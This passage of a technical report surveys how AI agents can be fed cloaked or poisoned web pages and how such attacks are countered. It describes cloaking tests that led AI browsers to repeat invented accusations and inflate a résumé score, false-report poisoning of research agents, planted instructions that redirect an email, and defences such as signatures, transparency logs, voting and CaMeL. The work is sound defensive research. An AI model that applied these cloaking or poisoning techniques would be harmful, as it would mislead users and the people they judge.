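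Ueno's *Intent to Ship* (2019) proposed adding signed HTTP exchanges to Chrome based on a draft specification. Chrome, Edge and Opera support the format. Firefox and Safari did not, according to a 2024 copy of Can I use's *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*.

Google's rules for signed exchanges show that one address can have several legitimate versions. Sites that vary their HTML by User-Agent had to opt out when Google extended the feature to desktop search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Signed Exchanges Coming To Google Desktop Search For Some Sites* (2022). Chrome for Developers' *Signed Exchanges launched for desktop sites* explains that sites that personalise pages on the server have to mark them with a special header. Both rules depend on the site's honesty, so a site that wants to deceive agents can sign a second version for them without declaring it.

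### Content credentials for images and text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google and the BBC, publishes a standard for signed records that travel with a file. It calls these records Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes how software creates one:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as how someone created or edited it. One mandatory assertion, the hard binding, contains a hash of the content.
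2. It links the assertions together in a structure called the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a key whose certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature and certificate. If anyone has changed the content since it was signed, the new hash won't match the signed one.

The main signature identifies the tool that produced the record, such as a camera or an editing program. A publisher adds its own name in a separate identity assertion, signed with a second certificate. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of verified news publishers that software can check those certificates against (IPTC, 2026). IPTC verifies that each publisher publishes news, but not that the news is accurate.

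The C2PA standard began with images, and C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text documents in version 2.3. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports them. An HTML page can carry the record, or a link to it, in its header section. Source code and Markdown can carry a reference to it in a comment block. Software can also encode the record as invisible characters at the end of the text, so it survives copying and pasting.

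According to the documentation of another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves the invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that the scheme breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines those characters. A filter that deletes invisible characters to remove hidden instructions would also delete the credential, and a converter that extracts only the article would drop a record in the HTML header. An agent therefore has to check the credential before it cleans or converts the page.

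C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. But the public examples IPTC lists are mostly cameras, image editors, AI generators and video, and none is a news publisher signing the text of its articles. Signing a whole web page is awkward because a rotating advertisement changes the hash, so a publisher would probably have to sign the article separately from the rest of the page.

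### A notary for web sessions

TLSNotary lets a client prove to others what a server sent, without the server's cooperation. A second party, the verifier, helps run the client's end of the TLS connection. The two use secure multi-party computation, which lets them compute a result jointly while each keeps its own inputs secret. The client can't forge the check codes during the session, and the verifier can't read the page. Afterwards, the client reveals the parts it chooses, and the verifier confirms that they came from the named server. According to TLSNotary, the connection looks like standard TLS to the server.

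The verifier can also act as a notary and sign an attestation that the client can show to others later. Those recipients must trust that the notary didn't collude with the client. TLSNotary (2023) points out that a cautious recipient can demand attestations from several notaries, and then only one of them needs to be honest.

To document cloaking, an auditor could notarise one session as an agent and another as a browser, then publish both pages as evidence that the site served them. Each record can include the request as well as the reply, to show which User-Agent received which page. But notarisation doesn't help the auditor pass as a person, and one notarised session doesn't show that another visitor got a different page.

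TLSNotary isn't ready for routine browsing. It was still in alpha in 2026, and the protocol slows down on connections with long delays or low bandwidth because the two parties exchange a lot of data over several rounds. In a roadmap, PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, planned a production release for the second half of 2026 but listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused.

| Technique | Which server sent it | Who published it | Whether anyone altered it | Whether everyone gets the same version |
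|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Yes, to the client only | Domain only | In transit | No |
| Signed HTTP Exchange | No | Domain only | Since signing | No |
| C2PA | No | Yes, if the publisher adds its identity | Since signing | No |
| TLSNotary | Yes, to others too | Domain only | Since the server sent it | No |

### Two valid signatures on two different pages

Suppose a shop sells a heater that the manufacturer has recalled. The shop signs two pages, one with the recall notice for people and one without it for AI agents. Both signatures are valid because the shop published both pages and nobody has altered either. An agent that receives the second page can check everything in the table above and still not learn that the first page exists.

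The signatures would help after the fact. Anyone who obtained both pages could prove that the shop had signed them, and the shop could hardly blame a hacker or a faulty model. But getting both pages still requires a reference fetch that the shop mistakes for a person's visit.

To close the gap, the publisher would have to publicly commit to one version of the page before serving it. It would record a hash of the page in an append-only log, a public list whose past entries nobody can change or delete without detection. An agent would accept the page only with proof that it matched the publisher's current entry. Agents would therefore reject the shop's false page unless the shop logged it as the current version, in which case people's browsers would check pages against that entry too, and anyone could inspect the false page.

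This works only if clients require the proof. If an agent accepts unlogged pages from a site that normally logs them, an attacker can leave the proof out.

### Twenty hashes for a million pages

A Merkle tree lets an agent check that a page is in a log of a million pages with a few hundred bytes of data, without the impractical step of downloading the whole log.

The operator of a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) pages hashes every page, then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. Each further round of pairing halves the number again. After twenty rounds in total, a single hash remains, called the root, which depends on every page in the log.

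To prove that the log contains a page, the operator supplies the hash that was paired with the page's own hash in the first round, then the partner of the result in the second round, and so on up to the root. That makes twenty hashes, s₁ to s₂₀. The agent computes:

h₀ = H(page)
h₁ = H(h₀, s₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, s₂)
…
h₂₀ = H(h₁₉, s₂₀)

H is the hash function, and the page's position in the log determines the order of each pair. If h₂₀ equals the root, the page is in the log. To fake a proof for another page, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 640 bytes, and doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash.

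The proof does not rule out a second version of the page. The shop could log its honest page at position 5 and its false page at position 700,000. Each page would have its own twenty hashes leading to the same root, and both proofs would be valid. Someone who searched the whole log could find both pages, but an agent checking one proof would not.

A log can prevent this by arranging the tree by web address. Each address then has only one possible position, so a given root can contain only one version of the shop's page. The log's operator could still cheat by showing agents one root and browsers another. To catch that, independent witnesses each keep the last root they signed, and sign a new one only after checking that it extends the old history. Clients accept only roots signed by witnesses they trust, so the operator would need a witness's help to maintain two histories.

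The shop could also swap its entry just before an agent's visit and swap it back afterwards. The log would record both changes, and if old entries expired quickly, people who visited in between would get the false page too.

### WAICT covers code more than content

The most developed proposal of this kind for websites is Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). Browser makers, Cloudflare and developers of encrypted messaging are designing it, with the backing of the W3C, the web's main standards body, to protect people who use encrypted messaging in a browser. A compromised server could use cloaking against one of these users, sending them altered code that leaks their messages while everyone else gets the proper version.

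Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, sets out the design:

1. The site lists the hashes of its files in a manifest.
2. It sends a hash of the manifest to a transparency service. The service adds it to the site's own log and records the latest state of that log in a tree with one position per domain.
3. Witnesses check that every site's log has only grown, then sign the root of the tree.
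4. The site sends visitors the manifest, the signed root and the proofs along with the page. The browser checks them and blocks files that don't match.

Browsers would also carry a list of participating sites, so an attacker couldn't turn off the checks by omitting the proofs. A site could leave the scheme, but the service would record its departure. Rosenberg suggests browsers could enforce a waiting period, such as 24 hours, before accepting that a site has left.

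WAICT limits how many versions of a site can be live at once, but it still allows more than one. A site can serve any manifest whose signed root hasn't expired, and different transparency services may hold different versions. Rosenberg therefore suggests that signatures expire after about a week. He thinks auditors could manage eight simultaneous versions, but not 100,000. A site needs only two versions for cloaking, one for people and one for agents, although both would be in the public record.

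Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* describes the scheme as binding a site's client-side code to the manifest. Mozilla's test code shows that, in the Firefox prototype, a site lists the types of file to check, such as scripts and style sheets. Rosenberg's sample manifest also includes an HTML file, so the scheme could in principle protect a fixed page too. But many shops and newspapers use scripts that request prices or articles from the server as data, so visitors running identical, properly logged code could still receive different text. A logged script could also choose the text according to the visitor's fingerprint, though an auditor could read that script.

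Two related systems already check code. Code Verify, a browser extension from Meta, compares WhatsApp Web's code with a hash that Meta has given to Cloudflare. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT* describes an extension that refuses to load an enrolled site if its code doesn't match a signed and publicly logged manifest. A spring 2026 copy of the extension's Firefox download page showed 15 users. In June 2026, WAICT had draft specifications and an experimental version in Firefox's test edition, according to Huigens (2026). WAICT's logs are meant for detection, not prevention, according to the slides of a 2026 talk by Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues.

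None of these projects aims to log the text that ordinary sites serve, but the same mathematics would work for that too. A newspaper with 100,000 articles could arrange them in its own Merkle tree and log only the root. Linking an article to the newspaper's log entry would then take about 17 more hashes. The agent's fetching tool would have to check these hashes itself, because a simple fetcher has no browser to do it.

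### Checking from several places

Certificate authorities already compare what a site returns to different visitors. Before issuing a certificate, they test whether the applicant controls the domain, for example by requesting a particular file from the website. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can pass that test and get a certificate for someone else's site. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites real cases in which attackers impersonated https sites this way. The forum, whose members issue certificates or make browsers, now requires authorities to repeat the test from several network locations, because diverting traffic near all of them at once is much harder.

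According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, the minimum number of remote locations was two in March 2025, has been four since June 2026, and rises to five on 15 December 2026. The locations that confirm the result must span at least two of the world regions defined by the internet's address registries. One location may fail to confirm the result if two to five are used, and two may fail if six or more are used.

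The rule makes TLS stronger evidence of which server sent a page. Agents' operators could use the method to detect someone altering pages on one network, or a site that deceives visitors from one country. It would do little against cloaking aimed at agents, because the site itself is the adversary. An honest domain owner wants every check to succeed, so DigiCert can publish its checkers' addresses and User-Agent strings and ask sites to let them through. A cloaking site could use those details to recognise the checkers and send them all the same clean page. Certificate authorities also look for one exact answer, whereas web pages legitimately differ from country to country.

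### What a single public version would cost

Some pages have no single correct version. A shop that quotes different customers different prices can't commit to one page for everybody. It could log the product description without the price, but then a dishonest shop could still quote agents a false price.

Public logs would be slow for live news because every correction would need a new entry and fresh witness signatures before readers could verify it. WAICT's service adds delay by collecting updates from many sites before sending them to the witnesses, so it suits a messaging app better than live election results. Even a site that never changes must fetch a new signed root before the old one expires, at least once a week under Rosenberg's suggestion.

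Translations are easier to handle, because a publisher can log one version per language. But every permitted variant gives a dishonest site another place to put a page meant for agents. If a log allowed a separate entry for Markdown, Time's machine-readable pages with their bank advertisements would pass every check. The log would still help, because anyone could compare the two versions without imitating an agent.

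Public logs also create privacy risks. A bank can't publish customers' account pages, and even a hash may reveal too much, since someone could guess a balance by hashing every likely amount. An agent that asked a log about each page would reveal what its user was reading. WAICT avoids this by having the site deliver the proofs. Content Credentials can expose the people who made a file. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own documentation lists loss of control over personal information as a possible harm. IPTC advises publishers to strip the earlier records from a file and sign a new record containing only what they are willing to reveal. This protects a source, but readers then have to trust the publisher's account of where the file came from.

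Small publishers may not sign at all because of the expense. According to IPTC, a publisher's identity certificate costs from hundreds to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, and adding signing to a newsroom's systems costs more. IPTC expects that people may come to distrust content without credentials. An agent that also distrusted such content would favour large companies over a local club or a specialist's blog. An agent that rejected every unsigned page could hardly use today's web.

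The opposite mistake is to trust a signed page too much. C2PA states that its credentials don't indicate whether content is true. A scammer can buy a certificate, and a reputable publisher can sign a page that includes a poisoned comment from a reader. If an agent's software marked such a page as "verified", the model might well give a planted instruction more weight than it would on an unsigned page. An operator should therefore use a valid signature to tell the user who made a claim, and give a signed page no more power to direct the agent than an unsigned one.

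## Checking claims when a page misleads without giving orders

A publisher's signature does not show that a statement is true, and a detector trained to find planted instructions is not designed to catch false claims. Suppose a shop sends AI agents a comparison of two electric bicycles that lists the rival bicycle's range as half the true figure. The rest of the page is an ordinary product comparison, with no commands, hidden text or requests for a password. An AI model that summarises it faithfully will mislead the user.

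A false biography or price does harm when the user acts on the agent's answer, so the attacker needs no access to the user's accounts, and limiting the agent's tools doesn't help. The operator has to check the claim, usually against other sources.

### An invented designer and five résumés

SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests of such pages. For the first, the security firm built a portfolio website for a fictional designer. The site showed ordinary browsers a conventional biography, but it gave ChatGPT, Perplexity and the AI browsers Atlas and Comet a profile that called her a product saboteur and listed invented failures and ethical violations. Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations as fact, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity questioned them.

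The second test used an invented job and five invented candidates, each with a résumé on a separate page. Four pages were the same for every visitor, but the fifth showed AI clients grander job titles and extra leadership claims. Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first, ten points ahead of the next. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people see, as downloaded files, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores did not change.

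SPLX, which sells AI security, tested only one biography and one set of five résumés, and it did not report how many times it ran each test. The tests also provide little evidence of how AI products handle conflicting sources, because SPLX invented all six people and nothing elsewhere on the web could contradict its pages.

### One false page among true ones

Later experiments gave agents conflicting sources. For *DRNOISE* (2026), researchers wrote 100 questions, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. An agent could work out each answer from either of two chains of records, but no single record stated it. The researchers then kept all the records and added one ordinary-looking report that directly stated a wrong answer.

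Accuracy fell from 96 to 26 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 89 to 1 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record every time, but once the false report was available it searched 4.5 times per question instead of 7.1. It could resolve the conflict when the researchers gave it all the records along with the false report, answering 91 of the 100 questions correctly, but as an agent it usually stopped searching before it had the evidence.

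Telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific instruction to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67, but the person who wrote the instruction knew what the attack looked like. The set-up also favours the attacker, because the true answer takes more work to find than the false one. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4 scored 63 without any extra instruction.

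*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write long research reports. One misleading document raised the share of reports endorsing a false conclusion from 0 to 54.7 per cent on average. The share was similar whether the document appeared near the top of the search results (66.2 per cent) or near the bottom (64.5 per cent). The test used only documents that five different models had all judged misleading when asked to check them. Models can evidently spot a falsehood in a dedicated check and still adopt it while working on something else. Asking the agent to verify its sources, or having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

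The falsehoods hardest to verify do the most damage, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026). The survey cites a test in which one unreliable website among real search results misled agents in up to 90.5 per cent of cases.

### What companies ask of AI readers

Some companies publish advice for AI systems that falls between a false claim and an injected command. Chen and colleagues surveyed popular sites and found about 70 that use their llms.txt file to tell models how to describe the company, which of its pages to prefer over outside sources, or which of its products to recommend when a user asks a general question. Anyone can open these files, so they aren't cloaked, but few people who read the agent's answer will open them.

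To measure the effect, the researchers took 66 of these directives and had a model write 118 questions, covering 59 sites, whose answers a directive would change. Six open models answered each question using the site's homepage and the part of its llms.txt file around the directive, once with the directive included and once with it removed. A judge model then decided whether each answer followed the directive, without knowing which version the answering model had seen.

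| Answers that followed the directive | Directive removed | Directive kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 50.0% | 56.9% | +6.9 points |
| Site's text marked as untrusted | 46.8% | 53.5% | +6.7 points |

Half of the answers matched the directive even when the models never saw it, presumably because the homepage makes the same sales pitch. Seeing the directive changed about 7% of answers, with a margin of error from about 3% to 11%. Marking the text as untrusted lowered the match rate by about three points both with and without the directive, so the directive's effect barely changed. The effect is probably smaller on everyday questions, since the researchers chose questions where the directives mattered. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial assistants.

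### Asking each source separately

Corroboration means checking a claim against other sources. Putting ten pages into one prompt is a poor way to do it, because text on one page can change how the model reads the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a method called RobustRAG that keeps the pages apart. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. RobustRAG works in three steps:

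1. The model answers the question from each page alone, or replies "I don't know" if the page doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. The software drops keywords with too little support, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without seeing the pages again.

A poisoned page can corrupt only its own answer, so it adds at most one to any count. For multiple-choice questions, the software can skip the keywords and take a majority vote, which makes the guarantee easy to state. Let v₁ and v₂ be the votes that the honest pages give to the leading answer and the runner-up, and let p be the number of poisoned pages. The attacker cannot change the result if

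v₁ − v₂ > p

Even if every poisoned page supports the runner-up, the runner-up cannot overtake the leading answer. This holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the model and the question. A detector's test score, by contrast, applies only to the attacks used in the test. But the guarantee protects the most common answer among the unpoisoned pages, which is correct only if those pages are, and it requires p to be small.

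*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead of keywords, which preserves more detail in long answers. The model again answers from each page alone, and the software discards pages that produced "I don't know". A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives only those pages to the model that writes the final answer. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked search results.

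The selected group contains exactly the honest pages if the contradiction test makes no errors, the honest pages all agree and fewer than half of the pages are poisoned. For an imperfect test, the proof applies only when at most one page in five is poisoned and the number of pages is large. The researchers therefore simulated ten pages, with a test that wrongly reported 5 per cent of honest pairs as contradictory and missed 20 or 40 per cent of real contradictions. The risk of selecting a poisoned page stayed near zero with up to about three poisoned pages.

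They also measured accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions about the news. Each question came with ten search results, and for the attack the researchers replaced one of them with a false result.

| Method | No attack | False page ranked first | False page ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pages in one prompt | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

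Both methods preserve most of the accuracy that would otherwise be lost to the attack, and ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack. The accuracy that researchers can guarantee is lower. With the small Mistral 7B model, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent of the same kind of news questions correctly without an attack, but Xiang and colleagues could prove for only 38 per cent of questions that the answer would stay correct against any single poisoned page. For multiple-choice versions, the figures were 81 and 71 per cent.

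An attacker who knows about the contradiction test can endorse both the true and the false answer. In a test by Shen and colleagues with 50 search results, this raised the poisoned page's chance of selection from 61 to 72 per cent when that page ranked first. Accuracy did not fall, because the final model usually chose the answer that the honest pages shared.

### Ten sources, two of them poisoned

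Suppose a user asks when a tunnel opened, and the right answer is 1994. The agent finds ten pages, but an attacker controls two of them, and both give 1996. Whether the agent answers correctly depends on how many of the other eight pages mention the date.

| Honest pages with 1994 | Honest pages with no date | Vote | Majority answer | Lead greater than 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 to 2 | 1994 | Yes |
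| 3 | 5 | 3 to 2 | 1994 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 2 to 2 | Tie | No |
| 1 | 7 | 1 to 2 | 1996 | No |

With seven honest pages and two poisoned ones, ReliabilityRAG defeats the attack easily. It finds 14 contradictions, one between each honest page and each poisoned one, and keeps the seven honest pages. RobustRAG's keyword version does less well with its default settings. It keeps any keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, which means two of the nine, so "1996" stays in and the final model has to choose between the years. To withstand two poisoned pages, an operator needs to set the threshold to at least three answers.

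The lower rows are realistic too. In the searches that Shen and colleagues used, only 19 to 31 per cent of the results contained the right answer, depending on the set of questions. Those results were search-engine snippets, which often break off mid-sentence, so full pages would contain the right answer more often.

In the second row, the honest pages lead by three votes to none, so the guarantee holds. But the agent doesn't know which pages are honest, and it would see the same three-to-two count if the attacker had written two of the three pages that give 1994. A cautious agent should therefore answer only if the lead it sees is greater than the number of poisoned pages it wants to withstand. That answer would then still lead among the honest pages alone, even if every poisoned page gave it. In the third row, ReliabilityRAG would pick the group containing the highest-ranked page, so the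 attacker could win by ranking first.

Researchers mostly test an easier case. Both teams focus on one poisoned page in ten. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which presents a newer method of combining sources, poisons one of eight texts by default (a fifth, rounded down).

### When agreement proves little

The guarantee limits the number of poisoned pages, not the number of attackers, and one person can register twenty domains. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises a result by the researcher Douceur that preventing one party from posing as many requires either a central authority to vouch for identities or unrealistic assumptions.

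Weighting sources by their record does not solve the problem of colluding sources. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) examines four standard algorithms that estimate which sources to trust, and in each of them the total weight behind a false value grows with the number of colluding sources. Honest sources can also split their vote by writing the same name in different ways, while colluding ones can agree on a single spelling.

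Removing duplicates helps only against attackers who don't reword their copies. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that a filter for shared wording caught identical copies but missed reworded ones, and that filters based on meaning also flagged honest pages on the same topic. An operator can count sites known to share an owner as one vote, but owners who want to deceive will hide the connection.

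Attackers may not need many sites. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that for financial, medical and shopping questions, research agents often rely on a small number of user-written pages, and that an attacker can largely predict which ones.

Honest publishers can also make a false claim look well supported by repeating it. If a news agency repeats a claim from one poisoned page and forty newspapers print the agency's story, the agent finds forty-one reputable sources that all rely on that page. The agent should trace each claim back to the document or measurement behind it, and count those origins instead of pages.

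Voting page by page can't do that, and on the *DRNOISE* questions it would probably choose the false answer. No truthful record states the answer, so each would produce "I don't know", and the false report would get the only vote. Xiang and colleagues restrict their method to questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

Some facts, such as a shop's prices or the details in a company's documentation, have only one authoritative source. Other sites copy these facts or carry old versions, so whether they agree with the page is weak evidence. It is more useful to check whether people receive the same page as the agent, and a reference fetch does this better than a search of other sites.

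Recent events cause the opposite problem, because the one page that disagrees with the rest may be right. If a manufacturer recalled a heater this morning, nine older reviews may still recommend it, and a majority vote would discard the recall notice. Giving newer pages more weight would keep the notice, but an attacker can put today's date on a false page. Xiang and colleagues treat both dates and search rankings as open to manipulation for this reason. An agent that finds a conflict like this should report both claims with their dates.

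### Time, tokens and lost minority sources

RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as putting all the passages in one prompt. With Mistral 7B on one data-centre processor, ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per question instead of 0.17. Most of the extra time, 0.27 seconds, was spent answering from each passage separately, while testing the answers for contradictions took 0.03 seconds.

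Those tests used short passages, and whole web pages use more tokens. At about 2,500 tokens per 10-kilobyte page, reading ten pages separately takes 25,000 tokens. ReliabilityRAG then reads the selected pages again, for a total of up to 50,000. That is twice as many as an agent would use to read all ten pages once, and twenty times as many as it would use to read a single page. Checking every sentence this way would be wasteful, but it makes more sense for claims that could change what the user does, such as a safety warning or an accusation against a person.

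The larger drawback is that both methods discard minority answers before the final model writes anything, whether those answers are lies, specialist knowledge or another opinion. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority, which may not exist when a question has several legitimate answers, and they suggest presenting each view instead. Voting works better for dates, names and technical specifications than for advice on which bicycle to buy. Even for a date, the software can keep the rejected pages so that the agent can mention that two of nine sources gave another year.

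### Evidence the user can check

Quoting the passage behind a claim takes almost no extra work. A recruiter shown the leadership claims that earned SPLX's candidate 88 points could have compared them with the résumé on the screen. Ordinary code should copy the passage from the fetched text, because a model may misquote it.

If the user then can't find the passage on the live page, the model may have invented it, the publisher may have edited the page, or the site may have sent the agent a different version. The fetching tool should store the server's reply before any conversion, along with the address, the time and the User-Agent. Searching that reply for the passage will show whether the model invented it. If it didn't, a reference fetch from the same moment can help distinguish cloaking from a later edit.

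Saved copies of a million 10-kilobyte pages take up only about 10 gigabytes. But copies of logged-in pages contain private information, so the operator should delete them after a short period. Convincing an outsider who suspects the operator of altering the copies would take something like a notarised session. A quotation also shows only where a claim came from. *DRNOISE* warns that an agent can reach a "confident, well-cited, and wrong conclusion" while truthful records are still available.

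Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search engines tell users about any requests a site makes of AI, instead of relying on the model to ignore them. For example, an answer about software could note that the vendor's website asks AI assistants to recommend its product. Finding such requests automatically is error-prone. When the researchers used a model to sort text that only agents received, it marked 177 sites, mostly because of block notices and sign-in prompts. Showing an unnecessary note does less harm than blocking a page by mistake, but users will stop reading the notes if there are too many.

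Finally, the agent can abstain when it has only one source or its sources conflict. An agent that applies the cautious rule from the tunnel example will abstain often, since many searches turn up only two or three pages with the answer. Attackers can also exploit abstention. A company that wants agents to stop recommending a rival's product succeeds if two false pages make them decline to answer. The agent should therefore withhold only the disputed claim, answer the rest of the question and name the sources on each side. When asked about SPLX's designer, the agent could have replied that the only source for the accusations was her own portfolio website, where she would be unlikely to publish them.

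## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Some poisoned pages will get past every detector and cross-check. An operator can prepare for this by building the agent so that a model that has read an untrusted page doesn't decide what the agent does next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues more generally for treating the model as an untrusted component and making the software around it enforce the rules.

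### A planner and a reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. The reader processes web pages and messages but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the planner's instructions and stores the reader's output under a variable name.

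Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The planner then asks for a summary of VAR1. The reader writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and displays it on the planner's command. The planner sees only the variable names, not the email or the summary. The reader may follow an instruction in the email, but it can't forward or delete anything.

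The planner can safely receive a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the reader returned one of the permitted options. The planner must never receive the reader's free text, which could repeat an instruction planted in the page.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that exposes the planner to page text removes the protection. An attacker could also use the text on the screen to persuade the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

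### CaMeL writes the program before anyone reads the page

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document, but the reader has to extract the address from the notes. An instruction planted in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address, and the plan then sends the document there.

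The researchers' system, CaMeL, prevents this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen no emails or web pages at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the reader, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
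3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. It also records which values it derived from which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy may let an email go out automatically only if the recipient's address is trusted.

In Bob's case, the planted instruction still changes the address, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. It stops before sending and prompts the user to approve the recipient.

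Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and people who face constant requests for approval tend to accept them all. But separating the two models can improve privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer can do the reading, and the company that supplies the planner never receives the user's emails.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, to agents (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES gives every value two labels. The integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the value, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

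When the agent combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value was, and its permitted readers are those who could read both:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Under policies based on these labels, the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced that action. It may send information only to people allowed to read it. A looser policy for email can require a trusted recipient but allow the message to quote an untrusted page.

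FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program in advance. If the FIDES planner reads an untrusted page, every later decision counts as untrusted and the policy blocks the planner's consequential actions. To avoid this, FIDES hides a value in a variable if showing it would lower the conversation's integrity, and lets the planner see everything else.

When the next step depends on a value hidden from the planner, the planner can query the reader for an answer from a fixed set, such as yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so an operator may let it influence the plan. A choice among eight actions carries three bits. An attacker may get the reader to choose the wrong action, but can't add one to the list.

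### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It contains 97 user tasks and a set of attacks on them. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The percentages below are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
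|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent, but cut its average task completion across the four environments from 84 to 42 per cent. Hiding values raised the average to 50 per cent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41, mainly because o1 handled the variables better.

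CaMeL shows a similar trade-off in other teams' tests. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-4.1. Attack success fell from 47.0 to 0.2 per cent, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82.7 to 38.0 per cent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Both teams compared CaMeL with their own systems. Hempel and colleagues also ran every defence without a person to approve actions, so any action CaMeL would have referred to the user counted as blocked. With a user present, CaMeL would probably complete more tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's earlier AgentDojo results as near-zero attack success with high usefulness.

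Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS system recovers the lost tasks by delaying decisions. It monitors the agent from outside and immediately releases any action whose values come from trusted sources. It holds most other actions while the agent continues, for example by applying a file change to a temporary copy. Another model then reviews the held action, and what happened after it, before anything becomes irreversible. With this system, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, and 2.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. When KAIROS instead refused every doubtful action, completion fell to 42.7 per cent with no measurable gain in security.

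The gain in usefulness makes the protection less certain, because the reviewing model reads untrusted text and an attacker can try to manipulate it. On another benchmark, where the attacker revised its injections to beat the defence, 8.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent against an undefended agent. KAIROS used 17.7 per cent more tokens than an undefended agent on ordinary tasks, while CaMeL uses nearly three times as many.

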